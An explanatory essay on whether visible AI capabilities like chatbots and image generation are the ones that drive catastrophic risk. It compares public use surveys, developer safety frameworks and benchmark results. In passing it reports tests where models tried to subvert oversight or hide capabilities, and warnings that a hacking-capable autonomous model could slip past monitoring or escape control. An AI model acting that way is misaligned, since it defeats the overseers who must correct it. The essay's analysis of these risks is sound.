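# Are the most visible AI capabilities the ones that drive catastrophic risk?

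## The claim and the background it needs

Most people know artificial intelligence (AI) as a program that answers questions, draws pictures or makes short videos. The companies behind those programs also sell AI that writes and repairs software with little help, and they use it to build better AI. Some writers and researchers think that a catastrophe, if AI ever causes one, is far more likely to come from this software and research work than from the chat programs the public focuses on.

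In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla and was earlier at OpenAI, compared two OpenAI products in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. Karpathy wrote that the free voice mode of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, fumbles the silliest questions in people's Instagram videos. The top paid version of Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, can work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire code base (all the source files of a piece of software), or find and exploit security holes. Willison attributed the fumbling to voice mode still running on a much older and weaker model, whose knowledge stopped in April 2024.

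Letter counting is the best-known chatbot failure. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most 2024 models got such counts wrong about half the time, and the number of R's in "strawberry" became the standard test. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could now pass it, but users then found that it failed on "cranberry" (TechRadar, 2026). In July, OpenAI replaced the old voice model with one that hands harder questions to a stronger model in the background (Willison, 2026). Within a day, a TikTok user had asked the new voice model how many E's there are in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* covered the video.

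An old model running the voice interface explains only part of this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, calls the capabilities of general-purpose AI "jagged". The leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. The same model can therefore look foolish or formidable, depending on which tasks people give it. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) described doubters who know AI by its viral failures and heavy users who keep it working around the clock.

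### Six terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's o3 was one when the company announced it in December 2024, but newer models have since overtaken it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also applies the term to models that lead a single specialised field, and to the robots and other systems that developers build on top of frontier models. Lawmakers want a fixed threshold. SB 53, a California law of September 2025 whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets it at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training, including later fine-tuning. A model above that threshold legally remains a frontier model however far the field advances, so the state has told one of its departments to reconsider the definition every year.

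An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Codex acts as an agent when it opens a program's files, changes them, runs the program and tries again, whereas a chatbot that only explains how to fix the program does not. Definitions differ on how much supervision an agent may have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) specifies "little to no human oversight", while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* requires only that people intervene relatively little while the system works. If a programmer reads every change as Codex makes it, Codex is an agent under the second definition but perhaps not under the first.

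Agentic coding is software work that an agent carries out over many steps with little human guidance. The standard example is SWE-bench Verified, the test that arguments about AI progress have relied on most. It has 500 real faults and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's files and a description of the problem, and must find the cause and change the code. Testers then run checks that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and pass only if the problem is gone, and others confirm that nothing else broke (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, each model gets a single tool, a command line. The top scorer there, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, takes a little under ten minutes and costs about $1.29 per task.

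AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. For example, an agent might write the software used to train its successor. This differs from automating a task like bookkeeping because the resulting model may do better research, which may yield an even better model.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of a lasting loss of human control over AI or of political freedom. For example, a person with little training might make and release a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices do this. California's legal threshold is much lower, and an event can meet it without coming close to ending civilisation. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could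 contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI system for real work inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the system. An early example is Google, whose chief executive told investors in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Apollo Research, uses a narrower definition, under which a system is internally deployed only if it is available "exclusively" to the organisation that developed it. This excludes a model that a company uses internally for several months and then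 sells, although during those months outsiders can see no more of it than of a model that is never released.

### The four premises

The claim that the most visible AI capabilities are not the dangerous ones is really an argument with four premises.

1. The public sees chiefly chat, images and video.
2. Most catastrophic risk runs through other capabilities, above all agentic coding, cyberattack and AI research automation.
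3. Attention and investment follow what is visible.
4. The progress that matters is becoming internal to companies and hard for outsiders to judge.

The conclusion drawn is that society is watching the wrong thing.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply a mismatch between the AI capabilities people see and the ones that endanger them. That alone need not be a problem, since inspectors monitor nuclear reactors even though few people have seen inside one. The mismatch becomes a problem if premise 3 is true, because then journalists, legislators and investors don't make up for what the public misses. Premise 3 also combines media attention with spending, and these can differ. A company might get its headlines from a video generator but spend most of its money on coding.

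Premise 4 concerns the future. Stix and colleagues think companies will probably use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, perhaps for the systems' whole working lives. Researchers are the scarcest labour in an AI company, so a system that can do their work gives its owner a lead over competitors, and selling it to them would give up part of that lead. This matters because public attention would catch up, perhaps late, if companies kept releasing their best systems soon after building them and outsiders could tell how good those systems were. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulation does little to offset internal-only use, because governments and the public generally have no basic view of it and most legal duties begin when a company releases a system to outsiders.

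Premise 4 combines two obstacles. People may lack access to a system, or the system may be available to anyone but do work that few people can assess, such as a proof in advanced mathematics. Disclosure removes the first obstacle, but it does much less for a reader who has the full results and cannot tell whether they are impressive.

"Watching the wrong thing" can also mean two things. People might fear the wrong harms, such as fake videos, and overlook a system that can break into computers. Or they might misjudge the speed of AI progress, and conclude from a chatbot's blunders that it has stalled. Someone could easily make one mistake without the other, and the best-known statement of the claim is mostly about speed.

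### Lovely's essay

In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, published in TIME magazine on 8 January 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that AI progress had not stalled but had "just become invisible to most people" (Lovely, 2025). He was responding to the idea, taken up by the press, that AI was hitting a wall. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. Lovely himself had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, as he recalls in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a companion post on his newsletter, Obsolete.

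On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, one of the new "reasoning" models, which spend more computing time working through a question before they answer. It set records on several of the hardest technical tests. Lovely had already drafted his essay and thought he would have to rework it, because the results so plainly undercut the story of a slowdown. But the coverage hardly changed. He wrote that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks, and that the day after the announcement he could find headlines suggesting a slowdown at the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg.

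Coverage was thin, but Goldman (2024) reported the launch for Fortune the same day in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*. The New York Times also covered it, in an article that the website Human Progress quoted and that ran in Malaysia's The Star as *OpenAI unveils artificial intelligence that can 'reason' through math and science problems* (2024). Lovely does not count stories, so his claim that the press neglected the launch rests on his own reading of news sites. Goldman's article gives him some support that he did not mention. She described the advance in terms of products people already knew, writing that o3 might lead to better search, more coherent stories and chatbots that handle more complex questions. Readers also could not try the model themselves, since OpenAI was sharing it only with safety testers.

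Lovely's main example of what the public was missing was coding. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had been 4.4% a year earlier, and o3 reached about 72%. He also cited a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that gave agents and human experts the same machine-learning tasks. The agents did better when both had the equivalent of two hours. The median engineer did better with more time, but the best agents still beat well over a third of the experts at eight hours. Lovely's other example was a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best model of June 2023 had barely beaten guessing. OpenAI's o1 outscored the human experts in September 2024, and o3 scored higher still. He observed that few people would notice this progress because few do graduate-level science.

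These figures are out of date. By September 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 97%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models because there was so little left to gain. The most recent gains are somewhat suspect. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently. It judged 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, so faulty that they were extremely difficult or impossible. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training, which probably explains much of this. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

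Lovely cared about coding because he saw it as a step towards automating AI research, which he called the industry's "Holy Grail". In the companion post he borrowed an argument from Chris Painter of METR, which uses an imaginary dashboard with a separate reading for each danger, from biological weapons to political manipulation. If one reading rises, people can work on that danger. But if the reading for AI's ability to improve itself rises, the others stop being reliable, because a system that quickly teaches itself new skills could push up any of them next. Premise 2 relies heavily on this argument, which gives a reason to treat research automation as different in kind from the other capabilities on the list.

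Lovely's fear was political. Many people in AI, both supporters and opponents of regulation, think the US government will impose no safety rules until a galvanising incident, a "warning shot", forces it to. In Lovely's worst case, AI becomes extremely powerful and no warning shot is "fired (or heeded)" before a system permanently escapes human control. He counts a harmless but credible demonstration of a dangerous capability as a warning shot, and one published in a technical paper can go unheeded while public attention is on failures like "strawberry". One candidate he gave was a set of tests Apollo Research published in December 2024, in which leading models, instructed to pursue a goal strongly, sometimes tried to subvert oversight or hide what they could do. Lovely added that these models were not about to conspire against humanity.

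Lovely's essay originally cited a preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which claimed that materials scientists working with AI discovered 44% more materials and that patent filings rose by 39%. In May 2025 MIT announced, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), that after a confidential review it had concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. Lovely put a note on his newsletter post the next day, and TIME later removed the reference from the essay, with a correction dated 12 November. The coding scores never depended on that study, but it was the essay's only measurement of AI speeding up working scientists. The claim it was cited to support, that there is "some evidence" of such an acceleration, remains in the essay.

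## What makes an AI capability visible, and to whom

The public had four reasons to miss o3 in December 2024. People could not try it, its test scores were nothing they could watch, few of them could have checked its answers, and according to Lovely, many news sites never mentioned it. Each of these obstacles can occur without the others, so it helps to split visibility into four properties.

Access is whether an audience can use the system. Demonstrability is whether the audience can see at a glance that the system works. A glance is enough for a generated picture of a horse in a spacesuit, but a repaired database looks much like one that never broke. Legibility is whether an audience with the relevant information can tell how good the system is and what follows from that. Salience is whether the audience notices the capability at all, which depends on news, advertising and gossip as well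 as on the system.

People can be aware of a capability they have never used. In October 2026, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and very few of them can have watched an AI do it. People can also use a system without knowing how good it is. Ipsos (2026) polled American adults in March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. A quarter of those who had used AI in the past week were unsure how often, if ever, the service had switched them to a less capable or slower version. Among ChatGPT subscribers, 30% did not know which paid version they had.

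Visibility also depends on who is looking. The general public sees consumer products and whatever the news reports. Most investors can't assess code either, but they can see from sales figures whether customers think it is worth paying for. Legislators start with roughly the public's view, but they can call expert witnesses and pass laws that make companies hand over information. Specialists can assess AI work in their own field, as programmers can with code, but in most other fields they are members of the public. Rival developers probably have the best view from outside a company. They can run their own tests on a competitor's released model, and because they have trained similar models, they have a fair idea of how hard its results were to get. A model that the competitor keeps to itself is much harder for them to assess.

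### What Americans use

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% of Americans use a chatbot. According to Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), 66% of adults under 30 use one, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Among adults who don't use chatbots, only 5% thought it extremely or very likely that they would within a year, and 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them.

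Estimates of weekly use vary more. In the March poll by Ipsos, half of the 2,021 respondents had used an AI service in the past week. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a figure of 65% in May for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Use may have grown in those two months, but the difference in wording probably also contributed to the 15-point gap. Many people encounter AI without opening a chatbot. Of those who told Ipsos that they had used Google's Gemini, 47% had seen its summaries at the top of ordinary search results, which a person could reasonably count as using AI or not.

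Heavy use is growing faster. Edelman (2026) reported in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Figures from the spring, including those that follow, may therefore be too low now.

Far fewer people had used the other kinds of AI. Among past-week users in the Ipsos poll, 42% had ever generated an image, 15% had held a voice conversation, and 9% had used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Past-week users made up about half of the sample, so between 4% and 5% of all adults were recent AI users who had tried an agent. That estimate relies on people recognising an agent when they use one. In the same poll, 48% of users had asked an AI to search the web, and a chatbot that runs several searches before it answers fits the definition of an agent on a small scale.

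Coding is also one of the less common uses of AI. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 adult citizens, 31% of those asked had used AI to create or edit images, 13% had used it for video and 11% for help with coding. Another 52% said they would not consider using it for coding. Most people have no code to write, so this may be weak evidence of their opinion of AI.

Few people pay for AI with their own money. In the Ipsos poll, 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves and another 3% had it through an employer or school. For Anthropic's Claude, the figures were 1% and 1%. About a quarter of respondents had a paid subscription to at least one of six large services, but most of them had Microsoft's Copilot, which often comes with the office software their employer buys. Someone who uses Copilot to tidy up a Word document has paid access to AI but may never have seen an agent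 work for an hour.

When Pew Research Center asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Fewer than 0.5% named agents, though many people may have heard of them, since the question covered only first associations. The answers support the premise that the public mainly sees chat, with weaker support for images and video.

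### Five cases

The table applies the four properties to five capabilities. The entries are judgements, and most of them change with the audience.

| Capability | Access | Demonstrability | Legibility | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | Almost anyone | High: the picture is the result | Anyone can judge the picture, few can judge what it implies about AI in general | High, except when a fake is good enough to pass |
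| Voice chat | Almost anyone | High: it talks | Misleading if the voice runs on an old model | High for blunders, which spread as clips |
| Agentic coding | Anyone willing to pay and learn | High for a new app, low for a repair | Good for programmers, indirect for investors, poor for most others | High for programmers and investors, low for the public |
| Machine-written proof | Anyone can read a published proof, but may not be able to use the system behind it | Low: pages of symbols | A few mathematicians in the same field | High for a few days, if the problem is famous |
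| AI research automation | Small versions: anyone with a coding agent. Full scale: the developer's own staff | Low: a score goes up | Best for the developer's staff, partial for rivals, poor for others | High for rivals and specialists, low elsewhere |

People notice AI image generation less as it improves, because the most convincing pictures pass for real photos. In a YouGov survey, only 31% of people thought they could always or usually tell a real photo from an AI image, and 35% thought so about video. These figures are self-assessments, and a test might find people better or worse at telling the difference.

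Voice chat is known mostly for its mistakes. Only 15% of the AI users in the Ipsos poll had ever spoken to an AI, so many people who know about the mistakes must have seen them in other people's videos. Those who do talk to an AI may still misjudge it. Willison remarked that the AI you can talk to feels like it should be the smartest, but the old voice mode was not.

Programmers can see progress in agentic coding more easily than the public can. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, set a coding agent to work on Liquid, open-source software he first wrote in 2005 that turns templates into web pages. Willison reports that the agent proposed improvements, tried them one at a time and measured the speed after each. About 120 automated experiments produced 93 recorded changes and made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks. Programmers can quickly recognise this as a good result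 because hundreds of people had already worked on the code over 20 years. Liquid's 974 automated tests also guard against speed gains that come from breaking something. A shopper on a site that uses Liquid sees the same page as before, perhaps slightly sooner.

Investors can recognise the value of this kind of work without reading any of it, since customers pay for it. Most other people need to use an agent themselves to see what it can do. In early 2026 there was excitement over OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. One explanation, which Karpathy passed on, was that a large group of non-technical people, who until then knew AI as the ChatGPT website, were trying the latest agentic models for the first time. If so, the excitement came from wider access to abilities the models already had.

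Anyone can understand the headline "AI solves a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades", but perhaps only a few dozen people, those who work in the same area of mathematics, can judge the AI's proof. Mathematicians met an early form of this difficulty in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. They wrote the argument themselves but had a computer check well over a thousand cases, and some colleagues were reluctant to accept a proof that no person could read through.

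Software has since made part of the judgement easier. If a person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the headline. The program also can't determine whether the theorem is important, or whether the proof contains a new idea or a clever use of old ones. Those questions bear on how capable the AI is, and the public, investors and legislators all depend on the same few experts to answer them.

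AI research automation scores low for most audiences on all four properties, although a small version of it is public. Karpathy published nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code with which anyone can train a simple ChatGPT-style model for around $100. He then built autoresearch, in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. Lütke applied the method to Liquid. Anyone with the skill can repeat the experiments and see whether the model improves, but they learn much less about whether the method works at a frontier developer, where models are vastly larger and each trial costs more. Even the developer's own staff may disagree about how much of an improvement came from the agent and how much from the people who told it what to try.

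### Karpathy's two groups

In his April 2026 post comparing the fumbling voice mode with the coding tool Codex, Karpathy tried to explain why people disagree so sharply about AI. He described one group of people who tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their opinion. They laugh at its quirks and made-up facts. People in the second group pay for the best agents, such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They watch these agents solve programming problems that they would expect to take days or weeks. He wrote that the two groups are talking past each other.

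He added that paying more would not by itself move someone from the first group to the second. A person could pay $200 a month and notice little, because the models have improved far less at what most people ask for, such as search, writing and advice. He gave two causes, which Willison also quoted.

Coding offers rewards a computer can check. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. For code, a program can produce the score by running tests. Judging an essay or a piece of advice is much harder to automate. In November 2025, Karpathy set out three conditions for this kind of training: the model must be able to start the task afresh, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one.

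The other cause Karpathy gives is commercial. Coding and similar technical work are worth more to businesses, so the largest part of a developer's team works on improving them. He gave no staffing figures, so this is best read as the impression of someone who has worked in such companies.

Checkable rewards don't explain the most famous failures. Counting the letters in a word is about as easy to check as a task can be, so if checkable rewards were enough, models would have mastered it long ago. The voice model's age explains part of this, and the commercial cause probably explains more, since few businesses will pay for letter counting.

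Progress may not stay so uneven. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, which covered Karpathy's post, mentioned rumours from the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", a way of scoring answers in every field. Nothing concrete had come of the rumours. If a similar method worked, writing and advice might start to improve as quickly as code, and the general public would see the difference without knowing how to program.

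The second group can misjudge AI too. These people watch AI do the work it does best, and they may assume that it is as good at everything else. Karpathy joked that they suffer most from "AI Psychosis". Expert opinion also goes out of date quickly, as Karpathy's did within five months. In October 2025 he was defending his view that Claude Code and Codex had been a net hindrance on nanochat. By late February 2026 he thought that coding agents had basically started working in December, and in March his autoresearch project had an agent running experiments on nanochat.

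### Free models and finished questions

The complaint about free models is older than today's coding agents. In December 2023 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, reported that when he asked audiences at his talks about ChatGPT, almost everyone raised a hand for the free version and almost no one for GPT-4, the better, paid model. He thought that by giving away the "bad" AI, OpenAI was causing people to miss why a minority found the technology so important.

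A show of hands at a professor's talks is weak evidence, but the 2026 subscription figures support the same conclusion. GPT-4 was still a chatbot in 2023, so anyone could see the improvement by paying for a month and asking it their usual questions. If Karpathy is right, people now learn much less from a month's subscription alone, because they also need a hard technical problem to give the model and enough training to judge the result.

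The economist Tyler Cowen offered a different explanation in *How to think about AI progress*, published on Marginal Revolution in September 2025. He divided what people want from AI into questions whose answers have little room to improve and hard problems, such as those in the biosciences. The first group includes the wide range of ordinary questions that the best models already answer almost perfectly, and questions like the meaning of life, which are too vague for a much better answer to exist. Cowen thought progress on the hard problems was steady and impressive but would take years to change daily life, because new drugs must go through clinical trials and regulators, and because many people are reluctant to accept even beneficial vaccines. He therefore expected people to complain that AI had stalled, and thought they would mostly be wrong.

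Cowen overstated how well models handle the questions he considered finished. He expected them to keep reporting three R's in "strawberry", but seven months later ChatGPT users were finding that it miscounted the R's in "cranberry". His larger point still holds, and it is less hopeful than Mollick's. If everyday answers are already nearly as good as they can get, giving everyone the best model would barely change what they see. The delays he describes also vary by use. A new medicine has to wait for trials and approval, but a new way of breaking into computers does not, so the public may feel some of the harms of this progress well before the benefits.

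## What it means for a capability to drive catastrophic risk

A capability drives catastrophic risk if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would noticeably lower that risk. This test compares the chance of a catastrophe over the same period in two worlds that differ only in whether AI systems have the capability. If the chance is R with the capability and R* without it, the capability's share of the risk is (R − R*) / R. The share is zero if the capability makes no difference to the risk and 100% if no risk would remain without it.

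A capability's share of catastrophic risk is how much the risk would fall if the capability were removed and people kept every other tool they have. A chatbot's ability to recite instructions that any search engine would find therefore has a small share, however alarming the conversation looks. The share also counts benefits. An AI that finds security holes helps defenders repair software as well as helping attackers, and removing it would take that help from both. If defenders gained more from it than attackers, its share would be negative, because removing it would raise the risk.

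Nobody can run this experiment, so any estimate of a capability's actual share of the risk is a judgement about how disasters might happen. Made-up figures can still show how the test works, and some of its results look wrong at first.

### An invented example

Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in the next ten years in three ways, at most one of which would happen. An AI system might permanently escape its developer's control (a 6 in 1,000 chance), which would take hacking skill to get out and the ability to work unsupervised for weeks to stay out. A terrorist might make a pathogen with an AI's laboratory advice (3 in 1,000), or a fake video might start a war (1 in 1,000).

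AI research automation would cause none of these directly, but it would give AI systems their hacking skill and laboratory knowledge earlier in the decade. Without research automation, the chance of an escape would be 3 in 1,000 and the chance of the pathogen 2 in 1,000. All these numbers are invented.

| Capability removed | Risk left (per 1,000, down from 10) | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
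| Hacking | 4 | 60% |
| Long unsupervised work | 4 | 60% |
| Laboratory advice | 7 | 30% |
| Video generation | 9 | 10% |
| AI research automation | 6 | 40% |

The shares add up to 200%. Hacking and long unsupervised work each get the full 60% because the escape needs both, so removing either one prevents it. Removing both would still lower the risk by only 60%. Each share is a forecast of how much removing one ability would lower the risk, so the shares don't have to add up to 100%. Someone who wanted them to could split the risk of the escape equally between the two abilities, which is the idea behind the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing joint credit. Hacking would then get 30%, even though removing it would be expected to lower the risk by 60%.

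The test can also miss a danger when one capability can replace another. If the terrorist could get the same advice from either a chatbot or an agent that reads scientific papers, removing just one would leave the chance of the pathogen at 3 in 1,000. Each would score zero, although removing both would lower the risk by 30%. Anyone using the test should therefore also try removing such capabilities together.

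### Harms, signs and accelerators

The capabilities that cause harm most often may not be the ones that drive catastrophic risk. In the invented world, fake videos might defraud or humiliate 100,000 people a year, while AI hacking has not yet hurt anyone. Video generation would still account for a tenth of the catastrophic risk and hacking for six tenths. A government could reasonably spend more on the harm that is already happening, but it could learn little from the number of victims so far about which capability contributes most to catastrophic risk.

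A test result can be a sign of danger without contributing to it. A high score on a virology exam suggests that a model could help someone make a pathogen, but the risk would be the same if the developer trained the model to fail the exam and left it able to talk a novice through the laboratory work. Developers' own tests mostly provide signs of this kind. OpenAI runs automated tests of "proxies" for dangerous abilities, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that a model can pass some of them without having reached the level of danger in question.

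When one capability speeds up the development of others, the phrase "everything else unchanged" is ambiguous. If we remove AI research automation from the example but leave the other capabilities at the level it helped them reach, the risk doesn't change. If we also count the delay to the other capabilities, the risk falls by 40%. Statisticians call the 0% a direct effect and the 40% a total effect. The total effect is the better measure here, because a pathogen is just as deadly when AI research automation contributed to it only indirectly.

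How much a capability drives risk also depends on the period considered. Research automation might have little time to bring anything forward within a single year, so a claim about how much it drives risk should specify the period. It also drives risk only if some of what it speeds up is dangerous, so research automation that brought forward nothing except better translation would not be a driver.

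### What developers and governments list

The published framework closest to this test is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks a capability if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. Lastly, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The "net new" criterion is a counterfactual test, but it compares a world with frontier AI to one without it rather than removing one capability at a time.

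Three capabilities meet all five criteria: cyberattack, AI self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In self-improvement, a model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if, for example, it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

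OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In May, it had also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (EU), but said that the older document "remains the foundation" for handling the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework sets a much lower bar for harm, 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. It treats self-improvement as one possible cause of losing control rather than as its own category.

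Anthropic often revises its list of capability thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, six weeks after version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The policy also has a threshold for AI research, defined as AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic also writes reports on the risk that its most capable models will sabotage its work.

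The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research, and it also deals with models that might undermine human control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four risks, which also appear in a model framework that METR (2025) wrote for developers, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. The survey by Bengio and colleagues covers far more risks, including unreliable systems and lost jobs.

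| Document | Main dangers it covers | Persuasion or manipulation | Image or video generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Out | No category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control | In, but with no risk levels | No category |
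| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research automation, sabotage by AI | No threshold | No category |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, AI research automation, loss of control | In, with a threshold | No category |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control | In | No category |
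| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, criminal use of AI-generated content, unreliability, jobs, human autonomy | In | In, as deepfakes |

Only the survey by Bengio and colleagues treats image and video generation as a separate topic, and that survey covers AI harms in general, including common ones that are far from catastrophic. In the other documents, a fake video could matter only as a means to something else, such as an influence operation. The lists generally include weapons and loss of control as serious dangers, and most also include cyberattacks.

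That agreement is weaker evidence than six documents might suggest, because some of them drew on others. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI then wrote its newer framework to satisfy those laws. An idea that one company had in 2023 could have reached several of these lists without anyone checking it independently.

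Manipulation is the main disagreement. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025 and now handles it through other measures, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigning. It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. The first reason depends on a definition that counts only deaths, injuries and financial damage. A government that used AI propaganda to end free elections permanently might kill few people and cause little financial damage, so the definition could exclude this case, even though a lasting loss of political freedom counts as a catastrophe here. The second reason is about who should act, not how large the danger is. The absence of persuasion from OpenAI's list is therefore weak evidence that it does not drive catastrophic risk.

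### Do the lists show only what developers can measure?

One of OpenAI's five criteria is that tests can measure the capability, so a dangerous capability that nobody has a good test for can't be on the main list. OpenAI puts some of these on a second list of "Research Categories", which get further study and lighter rules. One of them is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

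This matters because OpenAI describes a danger that combines the two lists. It warns that a model skilled at hacking could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, get past the company's monitoring and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. This resembles the escape in the invented example, where each ability had a 60% share. OpenAI tracks hacking fully and autonomy only in part, although removing either might prevent the disaster. It partly addresses this by requiring a report on safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself for any model that is High in a tracked category and also has long-range autonomy.

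Developers sometimes list a danger even though it is hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that it was getting harder to be confident of this and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It kept the threshold anyway, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

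Being on a list also doesn't guarantee that a capability is measured well. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework contains very little about the tests themselves, and expresses moderate worry about where OpenAI set the thresholds, especially for cyberattack. The lists are a reasonable guide to what developers take seriously, but a capability missing from them could be harmless, hard to test, or harmful in a way the definitions don't count.

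### Abilities that come together

The counterfactual test assumes that one capability can be removed without affecting the rest, but in practice capabilities often come together. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, had made significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. The company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and by 1 September it had concluded that it was. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

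It makes sense that the abilities to repair and exploit faults in code advanced at the same time. To repair a fault, a programmer must find the faulty line and work out which input triggers it. An attacker needs the same knowledge but uses the input instead of fixing the line. A model that gets better at one task will probably get better at the other.

Benchmark results suggest that this happens more widely. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls its "aggregate measure of model capability". It comes from fitting one equation to the results of many models on many benchmarks:

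score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and its score rises towards 100% as its capability increases further.

Each model gets a single value of C to account for its scores on every benchmark it took. This can work well only if models that are good at one kind of test are usually good at the others, and the results show that they are. Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in people, whose scores on very different mental tests tend to be correlated, and they call the common element the general factor, or *g*. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 (March 2023) has about 126 points, GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150,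 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) has 158.

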